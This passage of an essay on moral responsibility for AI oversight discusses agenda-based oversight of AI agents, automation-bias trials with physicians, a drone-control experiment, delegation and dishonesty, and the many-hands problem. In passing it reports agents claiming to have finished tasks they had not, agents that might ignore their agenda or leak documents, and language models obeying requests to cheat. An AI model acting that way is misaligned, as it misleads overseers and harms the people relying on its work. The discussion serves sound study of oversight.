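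The reviewer's self-control and intentions suffer too. If one proposal in a hundred is wrong, the reviewer sees about three bad ones and 297 good ones a day, and may never hear what happened to the borrowers. Sterz and colleagues note that when a system is this reliable, it is rational for people to turn their attention elsewhere. If nothing bad seems to follow, they can slip into what the psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey called "learned carelessness". A target for the number of approvals would add a conflict of roles, because careful checking would make the reviewer look slow.

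The reviewer is still responsible for choosing sensibly which 80 proposals to check and for telling a manager that the rest are going through unread. A manager who hears this and changes nothing is responsible for the unread proposals.

One remedy is to have software choose what the reviewer sees. Sterz and colleagues describe conformal prediction, in which the software proposes a set of answers that contains the correct one with at least a chosen probability. If the set has only one answer, the software acts on it. Otherwise, a person chooses from the set. This can make decisions more accurate. But if the chosen probability is 95%, up to one set in twenty may leave out the right answer, and a reviewer who has to choose from the set cannot correct the omission. Whoever chose the 95% figure should be held responsible for those cases.

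The other difficult job belongs to a reviewer who may only accept or ignore a recommendation. Sterz and colleagues think this might be enough for a tool that assesses university applications, provided that the overseer can also report problems to the provider. The reviewer has real power if, after ignoring the tool, they read the application and decide for themselves. But if the tool's ranking stands unless a committee reopens the case, and the committee never does, ignoring the tool is what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option, like a stop button that does not work. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports a drone experiment in which participants without a meaningful choice also felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the crash.

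An overseer's power to overrule a system can be useless if the overseer doesn't know when to use it. Kozlovski describes Herbert, a hiring manager who rejects an applicant on the advice of an accredited system. Herbert doesn't know that the system is biased against Black women, so he had no reason to ignore its advice, although he could have. Kozlovski concludes that Herbert is not to blame, and that he cannot answer for the discrimination either, because he cannot explain why the system produced it.

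The first conclusion is right if the accreditation was a good reason to trust the system, but the second goes too far. Like the manager who could not explain an appraisal written by a chatbot, Herbert still has to answer for relying on the system. The company or the provider also owes April an explanation of the bias.

Sterz and colleagues warn that overseers who must file a report whenever they override an output may stop using that power if they doubt they could justify the override. An organisation could reduce this pressure by also asking for reasons for a random sample of acceptances. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that more satisfying work would make fitting intentions more likely, although it would not give an overloaded reviewer more time.

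### Setting the terms in advance

An AI agent may act too quickly for anyone to review each step. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) sets out in detail what a person over the loop should do instead, before the agent starts and after it has finished. Its example is a secretary agent that handles dozens of messages an hour for the head of a research group. The agent sorts her correspondence, drafts routine replies, schedules meetings and declines low-priority requests.

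A supervisor who approved every message would defeat the purpose of having the agent, and would still miss harm that shows only across many messages. Students tend to ask for meetings at short notice, when journalists and collaborators have already taken the free slots. Each refusal is reasonable, but by the end of the week the agent may have turned away mostly students, which the supervisor would never have agreed to. It may also forward an unpublished manuscript to half a dozen people, each of whom had a plausible reason to ask for it.

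Baum and colleagues want the overseer to write down her distal reasons in a form that the agent can follow. This document, which they call a normative agenda, sets out purposes, limits on what the agent may do, considerations to weigh when the rules do not settle a case, and conditions for handing the case to a person. Hers might tell the agent to answer her correspondence promptly, never to send unpublished work outside the group, to put supervising students ahead of press coverage, and to ask her before refusing the same student twice in a month.

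The overseer can test a draft agenda on simulated messages before using it. Once the agent is running, she inspects what it has done, revises the agenda and repeats the process. Some reviews would cover a single session and others several months. At forty messages an hour, the agent would handle 1,600 in a working week, and reading them for 30 seconds each would take more than 13 hours. She therefore needs summaries that show patterns, such as the share of requests refused for each group of people, and access to the individual messages when something looks wrong.

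The software must preserve the reasons and exceptions in the agenda, keep records the overseer can understand, and put her revisions into effect promptly. Developers also need some way to make the agenda affect what the agent does. They can train the agent to respond to the agenda, build limits into the agent, or add external controls that block certain actions.

### How the secretary agent can fail

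Suppose a student complains that the agent has refused three requests for a meeting. Baum and colleagues distinguish four types of failure that could explain the refusals, and who should answer for them depends on the type of failure.

In a specification failure, the agenda is incomplete or unsuitable. The head of the group told the agent to protect her time and forgot to mention students. She is answerable for the omission, and she would find it hard to excuse because supervising students is part of her job. She would have a better excuse if the agenda had left out something she could not reasonably have expected.

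A translation failure occurs when software does not correctly pass a user's written agenda to the agent. For example, a user writes that students take priority except in the week of a funding deadline, but the software reduces this to a fixed list of contacts or keeps using last month's version of the agenda. The provider should be responsible for the failure, because the user had no control over how the software converted her instructions.

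In a compliance failure, the agent receives the right instruction but does not follow it. For example, it might refuse the student anyway, or send a manuscript to a stranger who has written a persuasive message. Baum and colleagues again hold the provider answerable, but admit that both translation and compliance failures may look like ordinary malfunctions in which it is unclear where the fault lies.

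An inspection failure occurs when nobody properly compares what the agent did with the agenda. If the weekly summary showed that most refusals went to students and the overseer did not open it, she should answer for the failure. If the software gave her a million lines of machine-readable explanation, the fault lies in its design. Baum and colleagues cite a test of working agents by Shapira and others, in which some agents reported completing tasks that they had not completed. A summary written by the agent is therefore poor evidence of what it did, so the overseer needs records from the email system.

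The student sees the same three refusals whatever the cause. To find the cause, someone must check the agenda as it stood that day, the version that reached the agent, the agent's actions and the record of the overseer's reviews. Without the version that reached the agent, the overseer and the provider could each blame the other. The failures can also occur together, since a careful inspection in the first week would have exposed a bad translation before the third refusal.

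Sometimes harm occurs even when nothing fails. Baum and colleagues think the overseer must then answer for the harm without being blamed, a position they call strict moral answerability.

Baum and colleagues' account covers one person who writes the agenda, inspects the results and revises the terms. They leave cases with several people in charge for later work. Organisations usually divide these tasks, however. In the law firm, the partners might write the agenda while only the paralegal sees the results. Responsibility gaps are most likely when several people are in charge.

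### Can anyone write adequate terms?

Baum and colleagues accept that nobody can foresee every message, so they do not ask for a complete set of rules. The head of the group can start from the duties her job already gives her, such as supervising students and keeping unpublished work confidential. She can also state exceptions as they come up. For instance, she may allow the agent to decline unsolicited media requests, then discover that one came from an old collaborator who also works as a journalist. Through inspection, she learns what she cares about but had not written down.

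This is a good answer for mistakes that are small and reversible. She can apologise to a student and arrange another meeting. But a manuscript that has gone to a rival cannot be unsent, so she can't wait to learn from the first mistake. From the start, she should forbid the agent to take such actions alone, and relax the rule later if it proves too strict.

Having the software hand unusual cases to the overseer helps only if it can identify them. Baum and colleagues cite a 2025 assessment by Kilov and others, in which language models did well on ready-made ethical puzzles but had difficulty separating morally relevant facts from irrelevant detail. Newer models may do better, but most of the detail in a busy inbox is irrelevant. A limit that does not depend on the agent's judgement, such as a block on attachments to outside addresses, is safer.

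Kozlovski's objection also applies here. If a student needs help on the day a funder expects a report, the agenda may give good reasons for putting either one first. The agent will still choose, and its choices may become a habit. Inspection lets the head of the group decide whether to accept that habit as her own policy. Until she accepts it, it is misleading to say that the agent is carrying out her wishes.

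### Luck and the appearance of control

Two people can take the same care with an agenda and get different results. Suppose an awkward kind of message arrives once in a thousand, on average, and two heads of research groups each try out the same agenda on 500 messages. Each has about a 39% chance of seeing such a message, so there is a 48% chance that exactly one of them sees it and corrects the agenda, while the other finds out after someone is harmed.

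Philosophers call this moral luck, meaning that people's moral standing seems to depend on things outside their control. Baum and colleagues accept that their proposal does not remove this luck. The moral standing of someone who writes an agenda no longer depends on how the agent happens to act in one case, but it does depend on whether the agenda happens to cover the cases that arise. Baum and colleagues reply that she is answerable either way, and that she has an excuse for a gap she could not reasonably have foreseen.

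That protects her from unfair blame only if people judge the agenda by what she knew when she wrote it. Once a manuscript has leaked, the missing rule will look obvious. Dated versions of the agenda and a record of the trial would help correct for hindsight. They could also count against her, for example by showing that she tried only 50 messages when she had time for 500. Luck still affects who has to answer, since nobody demands an explanation from someone whose agenda was equally incomplete but never met a case that exposed the gap.

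A well-written agenda and a schedule of reviews can create an illusion of control, because they look like oversight even if the agent ignores the agenda and nobody reads the reviews. Baum and colleagues concede that their requirements do not prevent this, but think the requirements make it easier to detect.

The head of the group could test tracking directly by giving student meetings a higher priority, running the agent several times on a copy of last week's messages, and comparing the refusals with those under the old agenda. If the agent refuses as many students as before, either the change made no difference to those cases or the agenda is not controlling the agent. She could find out which by adding a few messages where the new priority should decide the outcome. Someone else could test her reviews by planting a bad pattern in the records and seeing whether she notices it.

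Baum and colleagues judge that current agents do not meet their requirements in any demanding sense. They say organisations should postpone deployment where the risks are high and effective oversight depends on those requirements. An organisation that goes ahead cannot shift responsibility to its overseers by giving them an agenda to write, because it chose to use a system they could not control.

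## How well people oversee AI, and how responsible they feel

An overseer may have the authority to reject an AI system's output, enough time to examine it and good intentions, and still let errors through. One common cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept automated recommendations and disregard information that contradicts them. According to *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, researchers first described this bias in aviation and later documented it among users of software that supports medical decisions. Language models could plausibly make it worse, because fluent, assured prose can convey more confidence than the content deserves, but the review found no study that had tested this directly.

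Laws and policies that require human oversight assume that people can do it. Ben Green criticised such policies in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022). *Keeping an Eye on AI* cites him for the point that some oversight may not be humanly possible, and *Don't blame me* cites him for the risk that overseers become scapegoats. Green wrote before most people had used a language model, and researchers have since run controlled trials in which professionals check these models' output. Many of the trials are in medicine, where a test case usually has a known right answer.

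### Doctors and flawed advice

In the summer of 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan each had 75 minutes to diagnose six patients from written descriptions. All had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. They could use their usual resources and, if they chose, recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations for a randomly chosen half of the physicians. Three other physicians scored everyone's reasoning without knowing who had received the flawed advice.

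*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that physicians offered unaltered ChatGPT advice scored 84.9% on average, while those offered flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so some of them never saw the errors.

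These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half the recommendations in the flawed group were unaltered. If physicians in that group did as well as the other group on the three cases with unaltered recommendations, their first choice was right in about 62% of the cases with planted errors.

Since everyone had taken the course, the trial cannot show whether the course helped, only that it did not make physicians immune to flawed advice. The trial also had no group without AI, so it does not show whether flawed advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong advice reduced their accuracy to well below what they achieved unaided.

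Long experience offers some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers' accuracy was 79.7% when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers' accuracy fell less, from 82.3% to 45.5%.

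These figures don't measure how often doctors miss errors at work. A hospital would soon abandon a tool that was wrong half the time, and when errors are rarer, people have less reason to be suspicious. Participants in a trial may also be more alert than they would be at the end of a night shift. But a doctor at work can examine the patient again or ask a colleague.

The experiments also tested wrong answers rather than omissions. A physician can disagree with a mistaken diagnosis, but the paralegal in the contract case received no warning about the bad clause and had to notice the omission, which may well be harder.

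### Explanations and warnings

Mao and colleagues wanted the contract assistant to show its reasoning and its confidence. Two trials from 2026 tested this kind of help. In the first, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each, with scans. A control group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's output in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with short justifications, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers did not remove the model's mistakes.

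| What the radiologist saw | Model's accuracy (first answer) | Gain over working without AI | Agreed with a right diagnosis | Agreed with a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% | 2.5 points (not significant) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

The ranges depend on whether the accompanying explanation was correct. Radiologists who saw the model's reasoning did best, and Spitzer and colleagues conclude that it helped them identify and correct the model's errors. It did help compared with the list, but radiologists who saw only a diagnosis agreed with wrong ones about as rarely as those who saw the reasoning. Much of the reasoning's advantage over a bare diagnosis seems to have come from better advice, which radiologists also followed more readily when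 it was right. In cases where the model was right in every format or wrong in every format, the reasoning made no significant difference, although another analysis that controlled for correctness still favoured it.

The list of five did surprisingly badly, given that doctors are trained to compare possible diagnoses. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list creates an illusion of completeness, so people stop looking for anything not on it. If they are right, an AI tool that lists five risky clauses in a contract could make a paralegal less likely to find a sixth.

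GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any of the four groups of radiologists. This can happen even when people catch most of a model's errors. Suppose a model diagnoses 80 of 100 patients correctly, and a radiologist accepts 92% of its correct diagnoses and rejects 70% of its wrong ones, roughly as the step-by-step group did. The radiologist then rejects about six correct diagnoses and 14 wrong ones. To be more accurate than the model, the radiologist must find the correct diagnosis for at least seven of those 14 patients, whose cases are likely to be difficult.

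Distrusting good advice is therefore also a failure of oversight. Medical Economics describes "algorithm aversion", a tendency to override algorithms even after hearing that they are more accurate. The tendency is strongest among highly trained experts. The article also cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, in which teams of physicians and AI did no better than medical AI alone. An employer that disciplines people only for accepting bad output will encourage them to reject good output.

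The second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), tested warnings on 72 physicians with AI training. They assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a red, amber or green rating of each recommendation. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

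That is a useful gain, though the interval is wide and the trial cannot separate the effect of the general figure from that of the lights. The case ratings were averages from three other language models from different families. Physicians were therefore relying on additional AI models to decide when to distrust AI, which works only if the models do not all make the same mistake. The lights also change who should answer for an error, because a physician has a poor excuse for ignoring a red light but a better excuse for accepting a wrong diagnosis under a green light than under no light.

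*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and occasionally increase trust in wrong recommendations. The same review finds that people defer more when output is harder to verify. This is a problem for the law firm, because the assistant's suggestions are hard to trace to any rule or precedent. A link to the relevant precedent would probably help the paralegal more than another paragraph of reasoning from the model.

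### Feeling responsible for a drone crash

*Don't blame me* examines whether overseers feel responsible when software limits what they can do. The researchers recruited members of the public online and analysed results from 274 of them. Each participant watched ten 40-second videos from a simulated delivery drone. Thirty seconds into each video, something went wrong, such as bad weather or a broken camera, and a sound signalled the participant to take over. The video then stopped and six possible actions appeared. The participant had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all.

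A simulated AI support system greyed out actions it classed as unsafe, leaving participants with six, four, two or one to choose from, depending on their group. In the first nine videos, the system was always right, so a safe action was always available. In the tenth, some actions looked plausible, but all of them led to a crash. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed with statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone."

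Participants with one available action felt less responsible than those with two, four or six. They also made more accurate decisions in the first nine rounds, and made them faster. The groups with two, four and six actions did not differ significantly in accuracy or in how responsible they felt.

The accuracy result is weak evidence about human judgement, because when the only available action is the right one, a participant can go wrong only by rejecting it or running out of time. More interestingly, cutting six options to two did not help, even though it raises the chance of guessing correctly from a sixth to a half. The support system removed the least suitable actions first, so it may have removed mainly those that participants would have avoided anyway.

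The participants who felt less responsible did not hold the developer more responsible. The findings on the AI system's responsibility are unclear. The researchers state in the abstract that ratings of it did not change, but in the results they report a significant difference between the group with one action and the group with six. They did not ask about the company that operated the drone or employed the overseer. The experiment therefore does not show whether participants thought that nobody was responsible for part of the harm or would have blamed someone who was not on the questionnaire.

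Losing the drone had no real consequences, and the participants were not trained operators. A professional who lost a real drone might feel responsible no matter how few options they had. The participants had also seen the support system succeed nine times in a row before it failed, which may have affected whom they blamed.

Most importantly, people can feel responsible for something without being responsible for it. No participant in any group could have prevented the final crash, so none met the control condition for responsibility for it. Participants with two or more options felt more responsible than those with one, but they had no more power to save the drone. If anyone was responsible for the crash, it was the researchers, because they arranged it.

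The researchers suggest that designers can remove bad options without making overseers feel less responsible, as long as a meaningful choice remains. But a designer could produce the same feeling by leaving in a second option that looks reasonable and never works. The researchers warn against such pseudo-choices, and the results of their final round show why. To find out whether its overseers can prevent harm, an organisation should therefore test what happens when they intervene, rather than ask them how responsible they feel.

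### Delegation and honesty

People who give AI systems instructions may also behave differently because the system does the work. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025, in *Nature*) reports 13 experiments on this. The basic task was to report the results of ten die rolls, for one cent per point reported. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so honest reports earned 35 cents and reporting ten sixes earned 60.

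The first experiment had 597 participants. Some reported the rolls themselves, and about 95% of them were honest. The others had to let a simple program report for them, and gave it instructions in one of three ways:

- They wrote a rule for each possible roll, such as "if it is a 2, report a 6." About 75% were honest.
- They chose a set of examples for the program to learn from, in which the reports were honest, sometimes inflated or always six. About 50% chose the honest set.
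- They set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". Only about 15% chose full accuracy.

In a second experiment, with 801 participants, one group again reported the rolls themselves, while people in the other three groups could choose whether to delegate. About half of those with the choice delegated, and the percentages among them were much the same as in the first experiment. Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by the moral discomfort of cheating, which is greater when people have to spell out the lie in a rule than when they can turn a dial and leave the details to the machine.

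The figure for the dial may exaggerate how many people meant to cheat. Only one of its seven positions counted as honest, so setting it at random would have counted as dishonest about 86% of the time, almost exactly the rate in the experiment. Some participants may also have picked a middle position as a compromise without thinking of it as lying. The fall in honesty from 95% to 75% is stronger evidence of deliberate cheating, because a participant had to write a false rule to count as dishonest.

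The results were milder when people instructed AI in ordinary language, as most now do. Köbis and colleagues asked 390 people to write instructions for both a human and a machine to report die rolls. Participants classified about a quarter of their own instructions as asking for some cheating, and the study found no evidence that they asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans to. In a similar experiment on tax, participants wanted machines to declare 82.9% of their income on average and humans 85.0%. How people give instructions therefore seems to matter more than whether a machine or a human receives them.

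When told to cheat as much as possible, the human recipients obeyed only about 25% to 40% of the time, depending on the task, although refusing cost them money. Four language models (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) obeyed about 60% to 95% of the time. Adding a firm prohibition on the specific form of cheating to the end of the user's instructions reduced the models' obedience the most. All four models are now old, so the rates for current models may be quite different, but a manager who replaces a human assistant with software still loses someone who might have refused to cheat.

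Vague instructions do little to reduce a person's responsibility, though they may make the person more comfortable. Köbis and colleagues checked with a separate group that people generally understood what a program would do after learning from each set of examples, so anyone who chose the dishonest set could foresee the result and could easily have chosen another. The same reasoning applies to a partner who tells an AI agent to get contracts signed by Friday "whatever it takes" and later says that nobody asked it to mislead the other side. These findings also support Baum and colleagues' proposal that overseers write down explicit limits for an agent, since people find it harder to ask for something improper when they have to put it into words.

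The experiments do not establish that participants cheated because they felt less responsible. Köbis and colleagues asked about moral emotions at the end of each study and found no clear pattern.

### The moral crumple zone

Other people may hold an overseer responsible regardless of how the overseer feels. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human takes the blame for a failure they had limited control over, which protects the technology's reputation. This can happen without anyone looking for a scapegoat, because it results from how organisations design the system and how the press reports accidents.

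One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them pulled the nose up, and the aircraft stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. Pilots learn early in their training to recover from a stall by pointing the nose down. The crew had enough height to recover, but the aircraft hit the water less than four and a half minutes after the sensors froze.

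The design of the aircraft made their mistake harder to correct. Neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing, and at one point one pilot pushed forward while the other pulled back. When the nose was extremely high, the computer treated the readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Lowering the nose was the right action, but whenever a pilot did so, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. The two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated aircraft, so they had little practice flying by hand.

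Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but not yet on this aircraft. The French investigators listed the frozen sensors, the feedback from the aircraft's systems, inadequate training and the crew's actions among the causes, but American news reports concentrated on the pilots. Elish argues that regulation encourages this focus, because an autopilot counts as working correctly if it hands over control as its certification specifies. If the handover then goes badly, only the pilots can be counted as having failed.

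The pilots made a fatal mistake, and Elish accepts that they should have had the knowledge and time to avoid it. They therefore bear some blame, even though the term "moral crumple zone" fits. Blaming them was unfair to the extent that it left out the people who designed the warnings, delayed the new sensors and let pilots' skills decline.

The operator does not always get the blame. The press blamed the computer for the overdoses given by the Therac-25 radiation machine. Elish points out that these accidents became public nearly two years after the first one, when investigators had already found the manufacturer at fault. Moral crumple zones are more likely to form in the first days after a highly publicised accident, when it is easy to see who was at the controls and nobody has yet examined the software.

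People are also willing to blame AI. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021), in *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, ran two experiments with 200 participants each, using descriptions of real bail cases. Participants blamed an AI system and a human about equally for the same decision or advice, but assigned humans more of the duty to carry out and supervise the task. After an accident, the person with the duty to supervise has to explain what happened. The experiments compared an AI with a human in the same role, not with the person overseeing it.

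In May 2025 the *Chicago Sun-Times* printed a supplement with a summer reading list of 15 books, ten of which did not exist. A freelance writer had used AI to compile the list for King Features, a syndicate that supplies material to newspapers, and had not checked it. He publicly took all the blame, and the syndicate stopped working with him. The newspaper's management said its newsroom had not produced or approved the supplement.

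Unlike the Air France pilots, the writer chose to use AI and could have looked up the 15 titles in about a quarter of an hour, so he was negligent. But the newspaper management's explanation was hardly a defence, since an editor who read the list might also have caught the mistake. The writer apologised for his own failure to check, but that does not excuse the organisations that sold and printed the list without checking it.

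### Unfair blame and negligence

It is clearly unfair to blame overseers who had no way to know what was happening, for example because a manufacturer withheld information about the system. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes how Boeing added a new subsystem to its 737 MAX-8 and cited the subsystem's success in a military tanker as evidence that it was safe. The subsystem worked differently in the MAX-8, and pilots did not learn of key differences before a series of fatal accidents.

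The physicians in the Pakistani trial are a harder case. They had about twelve minutes per patient, access to other resources and training in the weaknesses of AI, and they were completely free to ignore it. They seemed to meet every condition for responsibility. But if around four in ten first-choice diagnoses were wrong when the advice was wrong, one such mistake is weak evidence that a particular physician was careless. Even very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

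A common mistake can still be negligent. If every paralegal at a firm approves contract revisions without reading them, none of them can use the others as an excuse. Negligence depends on whether the person could have avoided the mistake with reasonable effort. It is reasonable to expect a paralegal to read the contract, but resisting a persuasive but mistaken argument depends partly on ability, and people cannot always do it by trying harder.

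Training an overseer does not automatically make it fair to blame them. A physician who has taken a 20-hour course can no longer claim to be unaware that language models make mistakes. But knowing about automation bias does not remove it, just as knowing about an optical illusion does not make the lines look straight. Training may therefore take away an overseer's excuse of ignorance without making them much better at catching errors.

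What the employer knew also matters. A hospital that has seen these results and still makes a doctor's approval the only safeguard should answer for that choice. The doctor remains responsible for what was within their power, such as examining the patient and looking at the scan before accepting the model's output.

A law firm could investigate the paralegal's mistake in a similar way, by giving the contract and the assistant's output to several other paralegals, with the same time limit and no hint that a clause was missing, and counting how many noticed. If nearly all of them did, the first paralegal was probably careless. If most of them read the contract properly and still missed the clause, dismissing the paralegal would be unfair, and a replacement would be just as likely to make the same mistake.

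## Whether sharing responsibility reduces each person's part

A paralegal facing dismissal over the missed clause could correctly point out that many people contributed to the mistake. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called this the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute in so many ways to a modern state's decisions that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible. The usual responses were to blame whoever was at the top or the whole group. Thompson thought both distorted the idea of responsibility, and preferred to ask what each official had caused and had done willingly.

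The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem to computing in 1996. Teams build software without any one member making all the decisions, and they use components from other companies. The person nearest to an accident is therefore often not the one whose decision led to it. With generative AI, one of those components is a language model that is itself the work of many people. The contributors in the contract case include:

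- at the model company, the people who chose the training data, trained the model, tested it and decided to release it
- at the vendor, the developers who wrote the assistant's instructions and designed its display, and whoever wrote the manual
- at the law firm, the partners who bought the assistant, the senior lawyer who released the contract and the paralegal who approved the revisions.

The other side's lawyer, who drafted the clause, and the client, who signed it, also contributed.

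### The dilution argument

The paralegal might go further and argue that so many contributors leave very little responsibility for each:

1. A harmful outcome carries a fixed amount of responsibility.
2. Everyone who contributed to the outcome has a share of that amount.
3. The more contributors there are, the smaller their shares.
4. With enough contributors, each has almost none.

If five people share the responsibility equally, each has 20% of it. If 200 people do, each has half a percent.

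The idea that there is a fixed total of responsibility to divide is doubtful. Michael Zimmerman rejected it in "Sharing Responsibility" (1985), and Alex Kaiserman calls it the "pie fallacy". Even if the total were fixed, only the average share would have to shrink as more people became responsible. The paralegal could have 60% of the responsibility while the other 199 people divided the rest.

Kiener's *AI and Responsibility* (2024) uses a standard example in which two assassins shoot the same person at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed. If responsibility were divided like a pie, the second shot would halve the first assassin's responsibility, and a murderer could cut his own to a tenth by bringing nine accomplices. Kaiserman proposes instead that a person's responsibility for an outcome depends only on facts about that person, the outcome and the relation between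 them. Other people can change those facts, for instance by slipping someone a drug that makes him violent, but their being responsible too does not by itself reduce his responsibility.

The case where both bullets are needed is harder. Zimmerman thinks each assassin is as responsible as if he had acted alone. Kaiserman thinks each is less responsible for the death because he only contributed to causing it, though he may be no less blameworthy. On Kaiserman's view, the first assassin would also be less responsible if the second gun had gone off by accident, even though nobody would share the responsibility with him.

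Sara Bernstein, whom Kiener discusses, holds that responsibility is proportionate to causal contribution, but finds that the size of that contribution depends on one's theory of causation. Two assassins might shoot a victim when both bullets are needed to kill. If causing something means transferring energy to it, each assassin contributes less than if one bullet were enough. If it means making a difference, each contributes more, because the victim would have survived if either assassin had not fired. Causal contribution is therefore a poor basis for assigning exact percentages of responsibility.

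*Collective Responsibility* gives a more ordinary example, in which someone who wants to push an enemy's car off a ledge into a lake needs three helpers to do it. Suppose instead that two people are enough, that both know what they are doing, and that either could save the car by walking away. Each is then fully responsible for destroying the car, though not solely responsible, and the owner can fairly accuse either of them of destroying all of it. "I only did half the pushing" is no defence, because the other person could not have pushed the car off the ledge without that help.

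The same is true when a vendor conceals a weakness in the contract assistant and a paralegal approves the revisions without reading the contract. The vendor's fault does not reduce the paralegal's, unless the concealment also gave the paralegal a good excuse.

The pie probably appeals partly because compensation does have a fixed total. If the client lost $1 million, the payments should add up to $1 million, so another payer reduces what the others owe. Blame has no such total, but responsibility gaps as Da Silva defines them are still possible. A case can call for more responsibility than people bear, even if one person's responsibility does not shrink when another person turns out to be responsible too.

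### Parfit's rescue missions

Derek Parfit found a similar mistake in how people count the good they do. Carter quotes two of Parfit's cases in the magazine column *Dilemmas*. In both, rising water has trapped a hundred miners, and four people can raise the lift by standing on a platform.

In the second case, only four people can help, and if any of them stays away, all hundred miners die. One of the four could go elsewhere and save fifty other people without help. This person should join the mission, because the right comparison is between a hundred lives and fifty. If each rescuer counted only a share of the total, joining would save 25 lives, and leaving to save fifty would wrongly seem better.

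Overseers who think they are responsible for only a share of the outcome would undervalue their work in the same way. Suppose a client avoids a bad clause only if a paralegal notices it, a senior lawyer reads the paralegal's note and a partner raises it with the other side. If the other two will do their jobs, each of them can prevent the client's whole loss, not just a third of it. Parfit's case concerns what people should do rather than whom to blame afterwards, but a paralegal who skipped the check because it seemed to be only a third of the job would be to blame for that mistake.

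### Small, replaceable and uninformed contributions

The dilution argument is much more persuasive when applied to someone who spent a week labelling sentences for the model company. It would be absurd to blame the labeller for the client's loss, because the labeller's contribution was tiny, another worker would have done the same job, and neither could have known that a law firm would rely on the result.

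The size of a person's contribution is not enough to explain this. A vendor's employee who spends a few seconds deleting a warning from a manual to help sales may be seriously at fault. A contribution can also be small in its effects, as when one label among millions makes almost no difference to the model. That is a better excuse, but it does not depend on other people being involved. It would be just as good if a computer had produced all the other labels.

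Being replaceable can affect what a person ought to do. In Parfit's first rescue mission, someone can either take the fourth place on the platform or save ten people elsewhere. A fifth person is ready to take that place, so the miners will survive either way, and the person deciding should save the ten.

The fact that harm would have happened anyway is a weak excuse for having caused it. Kiener describes a self-driving car whose owner, Dan, chooses settings that make it speed up and crash. If the settings had not caused the crash, a fault in a backup system designed by an engineer, Carol, would have. Kiener holds that Dan has to answer for the crash even though it would have happened anyway, and that Carol does not, because her system did not cause it. Carol may still have to answer for building a faulty backup. Similarly, a tester who approves a model that she knows is unsafe cannot excuse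 herself by saying that a colleague would have approved it.

Sometimes no one involved could have changed the result alone. Suppose the paralegal writes no notes because the senior lawyer never reads them, and the lawyer never looks for them because the paralegal never writes any. Each can say that doing their own job properly would have been pointless.

Parfit once thought that such cases required an appeal to what people do together, but in a rough draft, *What We Together Do* (1988), he said that this had been a mistake. He argued that only individuals can be blamed, and that blame should depend on what they had reason to believe. On this view, a paralegal who merely assumed that nobody would read a note has a poor excuse, while one who had sent ten notes and received no reply has a better one, though a partner might ask why the paralegal never complained.

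The labeller's clearest excuse is ignorance, which would also excuse a lone contributor. The number of people looks like the excuse because large projects tend to give people small, replaceable jobs and little information about the whole.

A stronger version of the dilution argument is that adding people may change what each of them can know. Suppose a firm divides a 40-page contract among ten paralegals, who read four pages each. A definition on page 3 makes a harmless-looking clause on page 38 ruinous. One careful reader would probably have noticed, but no paralegal sees both pages, so they all have a good excuse for missing it. Dividing the work has reduced each paralegal's responsibility, which merely sharing responsibility would not have done.

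Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, warns that an organisation's structure may also be the product of many people's decisions over a long period. The way the contract was divided may therefore not be one person's fault, even though whoever divided it is the obvious person to blame. Thompson adds that those who knew about a defect may have had no power to fix it, and those with the power may not have known, though they often should have. The supply chain in the contract case carries the same risk, because the model company knows the model, the vendor knows the assistant and the firm knows the contracts, but possibly nobody knows how the three fit together.

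### An abundance of answerable people

Kiener argues that AI creates an abundance of responsible people instead of a gap. By "responsible" he means answerable. He holds that people must answer for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm, even if they were not at fault.

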